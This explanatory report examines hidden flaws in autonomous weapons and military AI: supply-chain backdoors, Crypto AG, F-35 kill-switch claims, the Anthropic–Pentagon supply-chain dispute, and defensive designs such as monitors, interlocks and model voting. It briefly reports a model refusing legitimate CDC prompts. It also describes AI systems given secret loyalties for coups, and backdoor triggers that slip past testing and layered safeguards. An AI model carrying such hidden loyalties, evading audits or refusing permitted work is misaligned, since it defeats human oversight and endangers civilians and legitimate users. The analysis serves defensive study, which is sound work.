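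Slowness is also less of an obstacle to an attack on a weapon than to most other attacks, because a state can plant a backdoor in peacetime and wait. The backdoor has to stay hidden until it takes effect. As Maschmeyer points out in his summary for Lawfare, a victim who discovers the intrusion can remove the malicious code and patch the vulnerability. The backdoor also has to survive every software update until a war begins, if one ever does. But an army that needs six months to install a patch may discover the backdoor and still be unable to remove it in time.

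Control is a bigger problem for the attacker, especially if he wants to turn the munition on its owner rather than disable it. He can disable it just by stopping it from recognising targets. To turn it on its owner, he has to make it recognise the owner's vehicles, in an area where it will search, without revealing the fault in training. A small mistake could send it towards his own troops or a school. Subversion is therefore much more likely to produce weapons that fail than weapons that attack their owners, although the latter get more attention.

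Attackers normally have to do more work to reach more targets, but identical software partly relieves them of this trade-off. If 1,000 munitions run the same software, a backdoor that works in one works in all of them. This advantage comes from the shared software, so it would also exist in a remotely piloted fleet.

### What varied software changes

One remedy is to run several different programs across the fleet. Suppose the fleet is divided into ten groups of 100 munitions, each group runs a different program, and each program independently has a 0.001 probability of failing in all 100 munitions at once. The expected number of failed munitions is still one. The chance of losing all 1,000 falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10³⁰, but the chance of losing at least 100 rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. Most commanders would accept a higher chance of partial loss in exchange for a much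 lower chance of losing the whole fleet.

The calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. Ten programs can still fail together if they run on the same chip, or if the ten teams that built them used the same compiler. Different programs can also react to each other in ways that nobody tested. Vignard therefore describes a balance between diversity, which reduces shared flaws, and common standards, which help weapons work together.

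### When a failure looks like an attack

A munition that attacks the wrong truck in the middle of a war causes deaths, but probably doesn't change who is fighting. In a crisis, when two armies face each other and neither has fired, the same mistake could start a war. Scharre points out that a state can send a reusable armed drone on patrol before any war has begun. If the drone can choose its own targets, the state has partly delegated to software the decision to start the war.

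Suppose a munition from country A hits a radar in country B, and B's analysts have to decide whether A intended it. They believe that, in a week of crisis, there is a 5 percent chance that A will attack deliberately and a 0.5 percent chance that a flaw will cause an attack that looks the same. If those are the only explanations, the chance that A intended it is

5 / (5 + 0.5) ≈ 91 percent

In a calm week, the chance of a deliberate attack might be 0.05 percent. The probability that the same hit was deliberate would then be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 percent. A flaw is most likely to be mistaken for an order during a crisis, when that mistake is most dangerous.

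A's denial would not help much, because A would deny it either way. Scharre makes this point about 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The Soviet Union could have called Washington, but would have had no reason to believe the answer. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

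Petrov's reasoning depended on the small number of missiles reported. A flaw shared by hundreds of munitions could remove that clue, because if they all attacked at once, it would look like a planned offensive. Country A could offer better evidence than a denial by grounding every munition of that type, which a country that had just started a war would be unlikely to do. It could also show country B the faulty code, but then B would know how to exploit every munition that A hadn't repaired.

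The uncertainty can also help an attacker. Country A could strike B on purpose and blame a software fault. A third country that wanted A and B to fight could activate a backdoor in A's munitions and leave the two to accuse each other. Investigators might eventually find the cause, but governments may have to respond within hours.

If both sides use autonomous weapons, people may not have hours to intervene. In May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to each other. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre notes that nobody has the equivalent authority to halt a war. He calls the military equivalent of such a crash a "flash war". Vignard adds that somebody could deliberately provoke one with a cyber operation. Both argue by analogy, since nobody has recorded a flash war. The analogy is closest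 for automatic weapons that fire back at whatever fires at them. It is weaker for slow munitions with limited range, because commanders would have time to stop launching them.

### Doubt about one's own weapons

Weapons deter an enemy only if the enemy believes they will work. Suppose state B has found a flaw that disables all 1,000 of state A's munitions. B has to keep the flaw secret, because A would repair it if B revealed it. A therefore still believes its munitions will deter B, but B knows they won't. Each side may expect the other to back down, and they could end up in a war that both would have avoided if they had known the same facts.

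An enemy who has found no flaw in A's munition can still claim to have found one. A cannot prove him wrong, because no test can rule out every hidden flaw. The claim may lead A to spend money and lose confidence, although A will presumably learn to ignore enemies who boast too often.

Doubt about a weapon can make a government more careful, since commanders may keep a weapon they do not trust out of a crisis. It can also make a government hasty, because if A's generals suspect that the enemy will disable their munitions in the first hour of a war, they have a reason to use them before then. They may also have a reason to rely on older and more destructive weapons instead.

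Buying more munitions does not reduce this kind of doubt. If each one had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, A could buy about 1,111 and expect 1,000 to work. But if A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an enemy can disable them all, that chance is the same whether A owns 1,000 or 10,000.

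## Control kept by vendors, governments and insiders

Suppose country A bought its 1,000 munitions from a foreign company. The company writes and signs the updates and sells the spare parts, so it doesn't need to break into the munitions. Its government decides whether it may export the updates or the parts. The company might have hidden a backdoor in the munitions, such as a command that makes them useless. It might also stop supplying A in a war, which doesn't involve a backdoor, although public debate often treats the two as the same danger.

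| Kind of control | Does the buyer know? | How fast does it take effect? | How the buyer can prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden command that disables the munitions | No | At once | Hardly at all, unless somebody finds it |
| A licence that the supplier must renew every year | Yes | On the expiry date | Refuse the term, or pay for a longer licence |
| Dependence on updates, spare parts, data or remote service | Yes | Over weeks or years | Store parts, train technicians, find a second supplier |

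A supplier can threaten to use the last two as often as it likes, but threatening to use a hidden command reveals that the command exists, and after one use the buyer will never trust the product again.

### Crypto AG

The best-documented case of a state secretly controlling a supplier is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, bought the company through a Liechtenstein arrangement that hid the owners' names. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the operation, using an internal CIA history and a German account.

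The NSA helped design the machines' ciphers. The output looked random, but the underlying pattern repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to break the ciphers. Some friendly governments received stronger versions. As with the weakened encryption standards described earlier, the machines worked, and customers could see nothing wrong with them.

Only a few people at Crypto AG knew who owned it. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. He had apparently repaired the Syrian machines on his own initiative. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the CIA's involvement. Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War, but a company representative persuaded it to buy more machines. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company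 from the start and never became customers.

Buying from a neutral country did not protect the customers either. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known about the weak machines since 1993.

The case shows that a handful of insiders can keep this kind of secret for nearly 50 years, even when engineers and customers become suspicious. It is weaker evidence that hidden commands in weapons could stay secret after being used. Reading intercepted messages leaves no trace in the sender's machine and can go on for decades, but the owner of a fleet of munitions would notice if they suddenly stopped working.

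### The F-35 "kill switch"

For about a week in March 2025, the United States stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence. European politicians asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. Joachim Schranzhofer of Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch was more than a rumour, and that the Americans could ground the aircraft more easily through the mission-planning system. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35.

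The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that a kill switch existed. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it delivered everything customers needed to keep the aircraft in service. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that anyone could switch off the aircraft remotely, and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the idea.

These denials prove little. The Pentagon would presumably deny a real switch too, and the Belgian and Swiss officials were defending the purchase of software whose full source code their governments do not have. But nobody who claimed there was a switch produced any code, document or witness, so the claim is doubtful by the standards used earlier for recorded attacks.

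A secret switch would also be dangerous for the United States, because an enemy who discovered it might be able to ground American F-35s. The Americans could avoid this by putting the switch only in exported aircraft, as Crypto AG sold different versions to different customers. But maintaining two versions of the software would take more engineers, any of whom might reveal the switch.

Foreign F-35 operators' open dependence on the United States is much better established. The aircraft needs mission data, a library that helps it recognise the radars and other equipment it may meet. Most of the laboratories that prepare this data are at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, including some where partner countries' staff work. Operators also draw spare parts from a shared pool and rely on American software updates. Israel negotiated more independence than most operators, including the right to add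 its own electronics.

A cut-off of support would ground a fleet slowly. Suppose a country has 40 working F-35s and, for lack of parts, loses 5 percent of the remaining working aircraft each month. It would have about 29 after six months, 22 after a year and 12 after two years. Iran had received 79 American F-14 fighters by the time the United States ended its support after the 1979 revolution, and it kept some of them flying for decades with smuggled, copied and cannibalised parts. Old mission data might cause trouble for an F-35 fleet sooner than a lack of parts, because the aircraft could fail to recognise a radar that an enemy had just modified.

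A kill switch would therefore give the United States only one new power, the ability to stop an ally's aircraft within hours. That would matter if the United States were about to fight the ally, but withholding spare parts is enough to put pressure on an ally over months.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, became worried about an American supplier, Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

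The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. In autumn 2025 the U.S. defense department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law does not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The department replied that it must have full access for every lawful purpose, and that no supplier should hold a veto over military operations.

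On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, and formally designated it one in early March. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that he sent two notices, each based on a different law. Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in Washington.

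Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, set out the technical case in a four-page memo. He described Claude as a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter it in the middle of a military operation. The company answered with a declaration by its head of public-sector business, which the government did not rebut:

| What the department feared | Anthropic's answer | Position by August 2026 |
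|---|---|---|
| Anthropic switches Claude off or changes it during an operation | It cannot reach, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems | The department said this was not its true concern |
| Claude "drifts" as Anthropic adds new data | A deployed model is static and does not change by itself | The department offered no evidence against this |
| Anthropic delivers a new version that it has secretly altered | Cloud companies and the department test every new model before use | This had become the department's main argument |

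The third fear is the hardest to dismiss. Anthropic's evidence about deployed models doesn't address it, and research on model scanning shows that tests before delivery can miss a carefully hidden backdoor. But the same fear applies to every other supplier. The department conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

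As reasons for distrust, Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions, had become hostile in the press during the negotiations, and had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that its contract permitted. He later explained that the claim about an approval role referred to a meeting in which Anthropic said officials would have to call the company for an exception to its limits. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael cited.

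On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law in her case covers covert acts such as sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

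Supporters of the designation thought the judge had asked the wrong question. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The commander has to plan around what the model will do, whatever the supplier's reasons for keeping that control.

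The appeals court in Washington took a similar view on 25 September and upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for it because Anthropic itself says it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, but they wrote that Anthropic's motive was irrelevant under the law before them, which concerned what the company does. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

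The two courts disagree mainly about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Neither found that Anthropic had put a backdoor in Claude. The restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model are hard to classify, because a buyer can know about them without being able to list every request the model will refuse. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needed for its work. Nothing in Lin's order suggests that anyone intended this, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to solve the problem. But an unintended refusal can do as much harm in a war as a deliberate one, which supports the majority's reading.

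However, the majority's reading could leave buyers knowing less about what they have bought. Almost every supplier builds some limits into its product, and if an openly stated limit can count as manipulation, suppliers have a reason to say less about theirs.

The scope of the California designation also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, according to the Justice Department, contractors could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for national security systems. A secretly altered model could plant flaws in that software. The department could, however, forbid this use by other means.

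The dispute was still open in late November 2026. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, while Lin's decision against the other designation also stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Michael has not changed his mind, and in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) he asks who is in the department's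 supply chain "besides weapons developers", since Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development.

### Secret loyalties

The department feared that a company might secretly alter a model to enforce its own policies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, considers a more extreme scenario in which someone inside an AI company or a government gives military AI systems a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person or a small group. The insider could later use those systems to seize power.

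Coups normally need many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, special forces would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed. A machine with a secret loyalty would not refuse. The argument rests on roughly five premises:

1. Armed forces will let AI systems do work that now requires soldiers' cooperation.
2. An insider can give those systems a secret loyalty.
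3. So few people need to know that the secret will hold.
4. The loyalty will survive testing, and may pass to later models.
5. A fairly small number of loyal systems can be enough, if they act first and other forces do not intervene.

The first premise is a forecast, because people still drive most military vehicles and guard most buildings, though armies already use language models for planning and analysis. Buying from several developers also makes it harder to insert a backdoor throughout an army's systems, since an insider at one company can reach only that company's models. If most of the army's systems were built on one company's model, a single backdoor could reach nearly all of them. The number of suppliers may therefore matter as much as the amount of automation.

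An insider who controls the training can fairly easily plant a single harmful response to a trigger. Planting a broad loyalty is harder, because the model would have to work out what helps whoever it serves in situations that nobody foresaw, and hide this from everyone else. No public experiment has shown this in a military system. The example munition's recognition model only labels pictures, so it could not be loyal to anyone. It could still contain a trigger that makes it ignore the plotters' vehicles, which might be enough for a coup.

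Secrecy depends mostly on how many people know. Suppose each conspirator has a 2 percent chance of exposing the plot in any year, independently of the others. The chance of keeping the secret for five years would be about 60 percent (0.98²⁵) for five people and about 0.6 percent (0.98²⁵⁰) for 50. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to do more of the work of building AI, which could reduce the number of people who have to know. A small circle can keep a secret even longer than this calculation suggests, as happened at Crypto AG. But two intelligence services protected Crypto AG's staff, who risked much less from exposure than coup plotters would. An AI company also keeps detailed records of training runs and code changes, which colleagues outside the plot may read.

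Testers have many chances to notice a hidden loyalty that affects many decisions. Plotters can avoid this by having one secret phrase trigger the loyalty, but then somebody has to get the phrase to every system at the right moment, possibly over networks that the government controls.

Testers have had some success in experiments. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth had no access to the weights or the training data, as is normal for a customer. The hidden aim was fairly broad, though, and all four teams could well have missed a backdoor triggered by a single secret phrase.

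Some evidence also suggests that one model can pass a trait to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked only when both models started from the same or nearly the same base model, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a plan for a coup. Still, a reviewer who read every line of the training data would have found nothing wrong with it.

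The fifth premise is plausible, since small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. But the plotters could not rehearse with the real systems without risking discovery. If even one system's loyalty were exposed too early, the government could shut down every system built on the same model, provided it still had enough people and independent equipment to do so.

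## Design measures and rules that limit a hidden flaw

No test, scan or contract can show that the munition is free of hidden flaws, so its designers also have to limit what any remaining flaws can do. Each measure works against some flaws but not others, and most can themselves fail.

American test officials now also plan for attackers getting into a system. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) presents a Pentagon guidebook on cyber testing whose goal is for the mission to continue even then. Testers are therefore supposed to examine how the system works after a break-in and how far the damage spreads.

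### Isolation

In an isolated system, one part can read or change another only through a few permitted channels. The munition's recognition model could run in its own compartment, which would take in pictures and send out labels. In the red-team tests of DARPA's aircraft, this kind of isolation contained attackers who already controlled one compartment.

Isolation can also be as crude as blocking a port. Standard describes a fictional computer system for emergency vehicles whose designers have disabled the terminals' USB ports and filled them with epoxy. An attack through those ports gets the lowest technical rating, 1 out of 5. An attack through the connection to the vehicle's internal network gets a 4, because that network cannot authenticate messages and the system accepts any message in a valid format. An attack through the equipment suppliers gets a 5, because test agencies have already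 carried out successful supply-chain attacks.

Isolation does not block a false message that is in the correct form, and the barrier itself can have flaws. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, design flaws in common processors that let one program read another program's memory even though the operating system had isolated them correctly.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

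The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for systems whose main software is too complex to verify. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which normally flies the aircraft;
- a simple controller, which flies less well but which engineers can check thoroughly;
- a monitor, which hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover.

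The difficulty is choosing when to switch. Suppose the munition must stay above 300 metres while it searches. It is descending at speed *v*, the simple controller can pull up with acceleration *a*, and the switch takes a time *t*. Before the munition stops descending, it will lose a height of

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 40 metres per second, with *a* = 20 metres per second squared and *t* = 0.1 seconds, the loss is 4 + 40 = 44 metres, so the monitor has to take over at 344 metres. At 80 metres per second, the loss is 168 metres and the monitor has to take over at 468 metres. A monitor with a fixed limit of 344 metres would therefore act too late in the faster descent.

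The monitor works equally well whether the munition is descending because of a buffer overflow, a backdoor or an honest mistake, as long as the result is a dangerous height or speed. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller has a simpler backup based on the well-tried control laws of the older 747.

But a monitor that checks only height and speed cannot distinguish a dive at a bus from a dive at a radar vehicle. No short formula defines a legitimate target, so Simplex can protect the flight much better than it can protect the people on the ground. It also depends on accurate sensors, because a monitor that receives a false height will switch controllers at the wrong moment.

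An enemy might want the monitor to take over. *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon* (Maathuis and Cools) mentions ContainerDrone, a framework that switches a drone to a secure mode when it detects a breach of a security rule. If the secure mode ends the mission, anyone who can trigger it can ground the drone without controlling it.

### Hardware interlocks on arming and firing

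A hardware interlock physically prevents an action until certain conditions hold. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Its makers had replaced some of the hardware interlocks of earlier machines with software checks. The older Therac-20 had one of the same software errors, but its hardware cut the power before anyone was hurt.

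Weapon designers have long used interlocks in fuzes, the devices that arm and detonate warheads. The American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical effects, such as the jolt of launch and the flow of air past the weapon. Bad software cannot easily fake either effect while the munition is in its crate.

After launch, though, both conditions hold and the interlock no longer stops anything. The designers could add a separate chip that connects the firing circuit only when it receives an approval code from the operator, so that a backdoor in the flight controller could not skip the approval. The chip's logic should be fixed at the factory, because if technicians can update it from the same server as everything else, an attacker who controls the server can change it too. A munition that has to choose targets without a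 radio link can't use this protection.

### Limits on time and area

A munition that flies at 100 kilometres per hour for two hours can reach any point within 200 kilometres, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres. If it may attack only inside a 10-by-10-kilometre box, a flaw in its target recognition can do harm in less than a thousandth of that area.

The limit works only if separate software or hardware enforces it and the munition can measure its position accurately. An enemy who transmits false navigation signals could cause it to place a village outside the box inside it. Motion sensors provide a check, but cheap ones drift within minutes.

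A timer is harder to fool than a navigation receiver. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 50 parts per million is off by about a third of a second after two hours. If a timer disarms the munition 15 minutes after launch, the munition can't attack anything more than 25 kilometres away, whatever position its navigation receiver gives. Designers have to make sure the timer doesn't take its time from the satellites.

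These limits make the weapon easier to evade, because enemies who work them out can wait until the time is up or move their radars out of the box.

### Signed updates

A digital signature stops the delivery driver with an altered USB stick, but not an attacker on the build server, as SolarWinds' customers learned.

An army could require two signatures on a munition's software, one from the prime contractor and one from a government laboratory that has built the same program separately and got an identical file. The munition should also reject older versions, even those with valid signatures, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw.

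Updating 50 of 1,000 munitions first and the rest a month later gives ordinary errors time to show up, but a dormant backdoor will probably still be dormant after a month. The delay still helps, because a bad update cannot disable the 950 munitions running the old version during that month. However, if the update fixes a flaw that enemies already know about, the delay leaves those 950 exposed.

### Lists of software and model components

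In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records events in programs written in Java. Many organisations then spent weeks finding out which of their programs contained Log4j. A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists all the components in a program, makes such a search quick.

The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 requires these lists. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, they must include every third-party component and the components those depend on. Military organisations must also assess third-party and open-source components for risks such as untrustworthy sources and foreign influence.

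A list of a system's components helps only after somebody has found a flaw. Before Freund discovered the backdoor in xz Utils, even a perfect list would have shown the correct version number and no sign of a problem. Afterwards, an army could have used the list to identify within minutes which systems to disconnect. Such lists usually leave out the compiler and the chip, and an enemy who steals a list can use it to look for components with known flaws.

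Lists for AI models are less settled. MeriTalk quotes the instruction as requiring a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". That clearly covers a language model that writes code for the flight controller, but it may not cover the munition's recognition model, which is part of the product. For the recognition model, the army would want to know which free model the AI company started from, which images it added, who labelled them, and the digital fingerprint of each file.

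### One backdoor traced through the layers

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in the free model the AI company built on. If a vehicle has two white stripes on its roof, the recognition model outputs "radar vehicle, 0.94". The attacker paints the stripes on a bus, hoping the army will kill civilians and lose public support. The munition has every measure described so far.

| Measure | What happens | Does it stop the attack? |
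|---|---|---|
| Component list | The free model appears under its correct name and version | No, though it speeds up the search for other affected weapons |
| Signed update | The signature is valid, because the AI company delivered the file it meant to deliver | No |
| Isolation | The model stays in its compartment and sends a label in the correct format | No |
| Simplex monitor | Height and speed are normal | No |
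| Time and area limits | The munition ignores the bus outside the box or after the time limit | Sometimes |
| Interlock with operator approval | The operator sees a bus on the video | Probably, if he looks at the picture |

Counting layers would give a false sense of safety. Six layers that each independently stopped half of all attacks would let only one in 64 through. Here, however, the first four layers stop no attacks because they don't depend on what is on the ground.

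Even the area limit protects mainly against bad luck. If ten striped buses were scattered at random over 2,500 square kilometres, a 25-square-kilometre box would contain one about a tenth of the time. But an attacker who can guess where the army will search needs only one striped bus there.

To guard against the false label, the munition could also carry a receiver that detects radar signals, and attack only if the signals match the label. A bus doesn't transmit radar signals, so the attacker would also need a transmitter near it. But the army would miss some real targets, because radar crews who fear such munitions switch their radars off.

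The layers that didn't protect the bus still limit what else the attacker can do. The backdoor can change labels, but the isolation prevents it from steering the munition out of the box or arming it in its crate.

### Different programs and shared mistakes

The army could also buy recognition models from several companies and combine their outputs by vote. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, mentioned earlier, tested this with ordinary programs.

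Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a separate reference program.

The individual versions were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27, including those six, were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If *p*ᵢ is the failure rate of version *i* and the versions fail independently, then the chance that none fails on an input is

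P₀ = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₂₇)

The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is P₀ multiplied by the sum of *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ) over all the versions. The expected number of inputs on which at least two fail is 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁). With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 126. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

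Some students who had never been in contact made the same mistake. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but occasionally gives the wrong answer on a computer because the computer rounds numbers.

Critics objected that students working on one small problem are a poor guide to professional developers. The tenfold figure could indeed be higher or lower elsewhere, but anyone who relies on the assumption of independence would still have to justify it. Diversity did help in the experiment, since three versions voting together failed much less often on average than one alone.

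Diversity may work better against sabotage than against honest mistakes. A saboteur at one company can reach only that company's model, and the other two can outvote it. The voting rule matters, however. Suppose each model independently has a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor, and its trigger can either create a false target or hide a real one:

| Rule for attacking | Chance that a trigger creates a false target | Chance that a trigger hides a real one |
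|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 1% | 1% |
| Two models must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two models to agree protects the bus but makes it easier to hide a radar. Using three models improves both results but requires three times as much computing.

These figures also assume that the models' risks are independent. If a tenth of each model's risk came from a free model that all three companies had used, the last row would rise to about 0.12 percent, mostly because of the shared model. An army that wants real diversity therefore has to ask its suppliers what they built their models from, which is another use for a list of model components.

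### What the American rules require

The first version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, from November 2012, already listed supply chain infiltration as a cause of failure, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

That wording only names the danger, but the main text of the current Department of Defense directive contains duties that bear on hidden flaws:

- Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.
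- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. Otherwise it has to stop or ask the operator.
- Its protection against tampering and cyber-attack must suit the harm that an unintended attack or an intruder could cause.
- The people responsible must be able to audit its technology and data sources.
- The armed services must test changes made after the first operational tests.

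Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapons reach the troops. None of these rules covers how to look for a backdoor, and a munition with one could satisfy the first half of the list if the backdoor's trigger never appeared in a test. The duty to make data sources auditable is probably the most useful rule, because it gives officials a reason to ask about the free model.

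The approval rules exempt semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to use autonomously, so a backdoor could make such a weapon search for targets by itself even though it had never gone through the senior review. A previously approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, and a retrained recognition model could easily be mistaken for a routine update.

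The Pentagon may already have updated the directive without announcing it. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, but there seems to have been no public report of a new version by late November. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and that the new text says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

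Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* quotes the same White House memorandum as requiring contracts to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system. Read strictly, this would stop a supplier from sending patches, since an update is a material modification. A White House summary quoted in Gokmen (2026), *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*, is easier to apply because it prohibits such changes only "without prior approval". Either version gives the government grounds to sue or cancel a contract, but neither can remove a hidden command that the government doesn't know about.

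In September 2025 the Pentagon also announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework, the procedure for deciding whether a computer system is secure enough to use. Officials had criticised the old framework as a paper exercise with static checklists. The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct covers a system from design to operation and relies on automation and continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring suits a network, where an intruder leaves traces every day, much better than a munition in a sealed crate. The new construct also encourages offices to accept each other's security assessments. This saves time, but if the first office misses a flaw, the offices that rely on its assessment will miss it too.

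Congress addressed AI more directly in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. It told the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on AI security and security requirements for AI suppliers, covering risks such as tampering with models and poisoning of training data. The effect of these provisions depends on what the Pentagon writes. The act for fiscal 2027 was still before Congress in October 2026.

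Guidance on testing AI systems is at an early stage. Standard's July 2025 presentation announced a separate appendix on cyber testing of AI-enabled systems for that August, to go with the new guidebook. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, a page from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, requires cyber testing of all systems during development, including prototypes, and of systems in service when their software, hardware or mission changes. But the page still refers to the manual with the detailed rules as "5000.UY", a placeholder number the manual had in July 2025, when it was awaiting a signature.

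### Faster buying and the time for tests

The Pentagon has strong reasons to hurry. GAO found in 2026 that the Pentagon's major weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and software that old contains many flaws that enemies have had time to study. In Ukraine, a weapon can lose most of its effectiveness within weeks once the other side learns to jam it.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. It will develop a new way of buying them that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in quantity, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details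 New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

Combat exposes weak radios and poor target recognition sooner than laboratory tests would, but it reveals little about backdoors. A munition with a backdoor set to activate only in a larger war will perform as well as one without a backdoor, and it may win the competition, after which the military would buy thousands.

The other measure, set out in a Pentagon memo, concerns weapons that shoot down drones. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, reports that officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and that anyone who refuses a request to use such a weapon must give written reasons. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues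 ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that the Pentagon soon reissued the memo, so some of these terms may have changed.

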